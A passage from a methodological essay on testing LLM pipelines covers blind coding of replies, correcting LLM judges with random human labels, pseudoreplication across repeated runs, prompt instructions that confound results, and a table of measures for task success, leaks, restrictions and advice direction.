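The size of the gap also depends on the coder. With the first coder's labels alone, its 95% interval is 0.360 to 0.568, entirely above the final estimate of 0.352. The gap is positive with either coder's labels, but its size is less certain than it appears from the published interval.

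The coders may have known each reply's target and path. The identifiers in Li's files contain both, and Li did not keep the prompts or inputs for the first coding pass or for the one that settled disagreements, so Li treats the coding as unblinded. A tester can avoid this by giving each reply a random code, shuffling the replies and keeping the key in a separate file. The conditional style of a reply might still reveal the path, but the target would be much harder to guess. Li's replies still exist, so people could recode them this way.

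In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, five model judges scored 240 handoff messages without seeing the experimental condition, the automatic checker's labels or what the executor did next. The judges' majority agreed with the checker 93% of the time on whether a message kept the restriction in force. On whether it kept the responsible person or department, the judges agreed with one another 93% of the time but with the checker only 65% of the time. They probably used a different definition from the checker's, which measuring only their agreement with one another would not have revealed.

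### Correcting an AI judge

Many teams have a language model score the replies, and justify this by showing that its scores agree closely with a few human labels. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that such agreement can still leave a raised risk of false findings. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A likely explanation is that when a judge makes few random errors, even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant.

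Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the replies and using it to correct the judge. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected score = judge's average over all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) over the sample.

Li's two scoring rules show how it works. If the first-option program is the judge and the whole-reply labels stand in for the human ones, the average correction on the mediated path is −0.648, and

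0.844 − 0.648 = 0.196.

A random sample would give a less exact correction, so the interval must also reflect the uncertainty in the sample. The tester needs a separate correction for each path because the program's errors differed so much between the two. The sample must be random because people who label only the clear replies will probably miss the ones that the judge gets wrong. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to make the correction.

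### Why five runs are not five cases

Li's 250 replies on each path came from only 25 decisions. Running the language-course question five times shows how stable its answer is, but provides little evidence about the decisions on desk lamps or car washes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it *pseudoreplication* to analyse such replies as though they were independent participants. The sample then looks larger than it is, and the confidence intervals are too narrow, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains.

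The size of the error depends on the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variation that lies between questions and not between runs of the same question. With R runs per question, the correct interval is wider than the naive one by a factor of about

√(1 + (R − 1)ρ).

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.744, which predicts intervals 1.99 times as wide as the naive ones. Intervals calculated by resampling whole problems were 2.05 times as wide. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the extra runs usually repeated the first result.

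Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. These figures come from code tests with a little randomness in the models' output. Li used the least random setting, at which repetition probably helps even less.

Adding new decisions would therefore improve the six-arm test more than repeating runs. Its 1,500 replies could cover 125 decisions with one run each. If ρ were 0.744 there too, the intervals would be about half as wide as with 25 decisions and five runs. But one run per decision can't show how stable the answers are, and good decisions take time to write. About 60 decisions with two runs each would be a reasonable compromise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs.

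Li avoided the main error by averaging the runs and resampling whole decisions. But this kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, usually gave intervals that were too narrow in Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 cases. A rough small-sample correction using the t-distribution widens Li's interval for the gap from 0.256–0.448 to about 0.25–0.46, but the pipeline's effect in this test is still clear.

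### An instruction that helped produce the result

A single line in a prompt is also a component, and it can produce the behaviour that a study claims to discover. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, passed short stories through chains of 15 agents and described the agents as relatively more accurate than people at passing on information. But their prompt told every agent to pass the message on in its own words "as accurately as possible".

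*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that uses language models to simulate social behaviour, reports a replication with three versions of the prompt. One kept the instruction, one left it out, and one told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. For each version, GPT-3.5 relayed 20 texts, each through five chains of 15 agents. Without the instruction, the messages' similarity in meaning to the original fell by an extra 0.011 per relay (p < 0.0001). The instruction therefore produced at least part of the accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported.

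The replication also has a clustering problem, because its analysis accounted for dependence between messages in the same chain but not between the five chains that started from each text. The evidence is therefore closer to 20 independent cases than to 100, and the p-value is probably too small. The chains without the instruction did not differ significantly from those told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), but the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

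In the original study, the measured rate of meaning changes also depended heavily on the scorer. For GPT-3.5, language models judged that 37% of the relayed messages had changed in meaning, people judged that 46% had, and a fixed threshold on an automatic similarity score flagged 76%. For GPT-4, the two automatic methods found almost no changes, while people found changes in 9.5% of messages.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the rate of drift means little for current pipelines, but the control is still necessary. A builder who tests a summarising stage with "be accurate" in its prompt is testing the stage and the instruction together, so someone has to rerun the test if a later edit removes the instruction.

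### What to measure for each purpose

The right comparison depends on what the pipeline is for. If it has several purposes, the tester should measure performance on each in the same runs, because withholding more text may reduce leaks but also lower the number of finished tasks. The tester should compare versions task by task, so that an easy task in one version isn't compared with a hard one in another.

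| Purpose | What to compare | What to measure | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | The same tasks with and without the original request at one stage, and with a single direct call | Share of tasks completed correctly | Crediting the request's content for an effect of a longer prompt, which a placebo can rule out |
| Leaks | The same file with different secret values | Secrets in each stage's actual input and output, and how often a guesser identifies the secret compared with chance | Searching only for the exact wording |
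| Force of restrictions | The same task with approval missing and with approval granted | Whether the handoff message still says to stop, and separately whether the agent acts | Scoring only the final action, or testing only cases in which the agent should refuse |
| Direction of advice | The same question with each option as the hidden target | Shares of replies that choose the target, choose the rival or make no choice | Treating the first option named as the recommendation |
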